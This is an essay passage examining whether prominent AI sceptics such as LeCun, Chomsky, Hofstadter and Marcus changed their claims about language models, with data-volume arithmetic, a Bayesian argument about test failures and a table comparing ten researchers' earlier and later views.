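LeCun has kept his conclusion and changed the argument for it. In early 2022 he said that no text would teach a model that an object on a table moves with the table. In March 2024, on the same podcast, he compared quantities of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second:

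16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 megabytes ≈ 10^15 bytes

The largest language models of the time had trained on roughly 10^13 tokens of about two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. By these figures, a small child has taken in around 50 times as much data, so LeCun concluded that text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence. But counting raw bytes is misleading, because most visual input repeats what came a moment earlier, while text is highly condensed. People who are blind from birth also reason well, so human reasoning cannot depend on that much visual data.

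He has also applied the argument about accumulating errors to each token a model writes. If each token had a one in a thousand chance of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, only about one in 22,000 answers of 10,000 tokens would stay on course. Reasoning models often write that much and still finish with a correct answer, so either they make such errors far less often or they can notice and correct their mistakes.

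Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models, which learn to predict the consequences of actions, largely from video and other sensory data. His work now depends on his view that text predictors are not the route to human-level intelligence. That claim has no deadline, but a rival system that outperformed language models would be good evidence for it.

Marcus told Hoffmann that current networks still have the weakness he demonstrated in 1998, when a network that had learned to copy even numbers failed to copy odd ones.

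### Two tests of the goalposts charge

Enthusiasts accuse the doubters of changing the standard each time a model meets it. Checking this requires a standard written down before a model met it.

Noam Chomsky doubted that statistical learners could master English grammar, including how it forms questions, without built-in structure. He expressed this doubt in papers with Berwick and colleagues in 2011 and with Everaert and colleagues in 2015. Neural networks learned much of that grammar within a few years, and by 2023 Chomsky was objecting instead that they learn too much, because they can learn languages that humans can't.

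One defense of Chomsky is that the failures on English questions were only a symptom of a deeper problem. He has always studied the human capacity for language, and he raised those questions because he thought they revealed what children know without being taught. This is a fair account of his aims, and his interest in impossible languages did not begin as a response to ChatGPT. But the 2011 and 2015 papers described the failure as a limit of the methods themselves. The criticism therefore applies to that prediction, which was wrong and which he never publicly withdrew, but not to the theory behind it.

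Hofstadter's absurd questions are the second case. In *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, a user on the Effective Altruism Forum reports trying some of them on GPT-4 and getting correct answers. GPT-3 may also have been less clueless than it looked. The LessWrong post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* reports that it could reject nonsense if the prompt allowed it to, for example by answering "yo be real".

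The charge that doubters raised their standards as models improved mostly fails in Hofstadter's case. A year after his article, he accepted that chatbots' words had some meaning, and he did not set a harder quiz. The standard for thinking and consciousness that he sent to his correspondent in 2025 goes back to a passage in his 1997 book *Le Ton beau de Marot*, which is older than any of these models.

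A doubter can still say of the absurd questions that they too were a symptom, and that removing a symptom does not cure the disease. Some arithmetic shows the price of this reply. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model lacks concepts. They expect a model without concepts to fail the questions 90 percent of the time, and a model with concepts to fail 30 percent of the time, perhaps because the prompt is unclear. If the model fails, the chance that it lacks concepts rises:

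0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75 percent

If a similar model passes, the chance that it lacks concepts falls to 12.5 percent under the same assumptions. The doubter can avoid this by saying that a model without concepts would often pass, say 60 percent of the time. But then a failure would raise the chance only from 50 to 57 percent, so the original list of failures proved very little. A doubter who counts failures as strong evidence must also count passes as evidence for concepts.

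Marcus's GPT-3 prompts and their answers had been on the web for a year when GPT-4 answered them. Success on such a test is weaker evidence than the earlier failure was.

### Ten people

| Person | Earlier claim | Later claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | GPT-3 has no concepts (2022) | Chatbots' words have some meaning, and machines may overtake people in five or 20 years (2023) | Expected abilities and timeline |
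| Chollet | More layers and data will not fix deep learning's limits (2017) | o3 adapts to new tasks (2024) | Expected abilities and timeline |
| Pearl | Deep learning is curve fitting (2018) | Text passes on people's causal knowledge (2023) | Expected abilities |
| Lake | Networks fail to recombine words (2017) | They can do so after suitable practice (2023) | Expected abilities, and some of the theory |
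| Harnad | Symbols need grounding in the senses (1990) | ChatGPT does not understand, but regularities in language help it (2024) | Expected abilities |
| Mitchell | AI does not capture human meanings (2020) | Models match people's scores, often using different rules (2025) | Expected abilities, in part |
| Chomsky | Statistical learners cannot master certain English questions (2015) | They learn impossible languages as easily as English (2023) | The objection |
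| Bender | Text alone cannot teach meaning (2020) | The same (2023) | Nothing |
| LeCun | Text omits everyday physics (2022) | Text contains too little data (2024) | The argument, not the conclusion |
| Marcus | Networks do not extend rules beyond their training data (1998) | The same, to Hoffmann | Little in the theory |

These ten people are not a representative sample of researchers. They are famous, and most became known as doubters because they held strong views and defended them in public, which probably makes them slower to change their minds than the average researcher. Journalists also distort the record in both directions, because they report it when a famous sceptic recants and invite sceptics who never recant to debates. Many less prominent researchers may have changed their minds without telling anyone.

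Several of the later statements also date from 2023, before reasoning models existed, and the people who made them may think differently now. Hofstadter's case shows that published statements can lag years behind private ones. The list includes only doubters, not people who expected much from scaling and were disappointed, so it cannot show whether opinion as a whole became more favourable to scaling.
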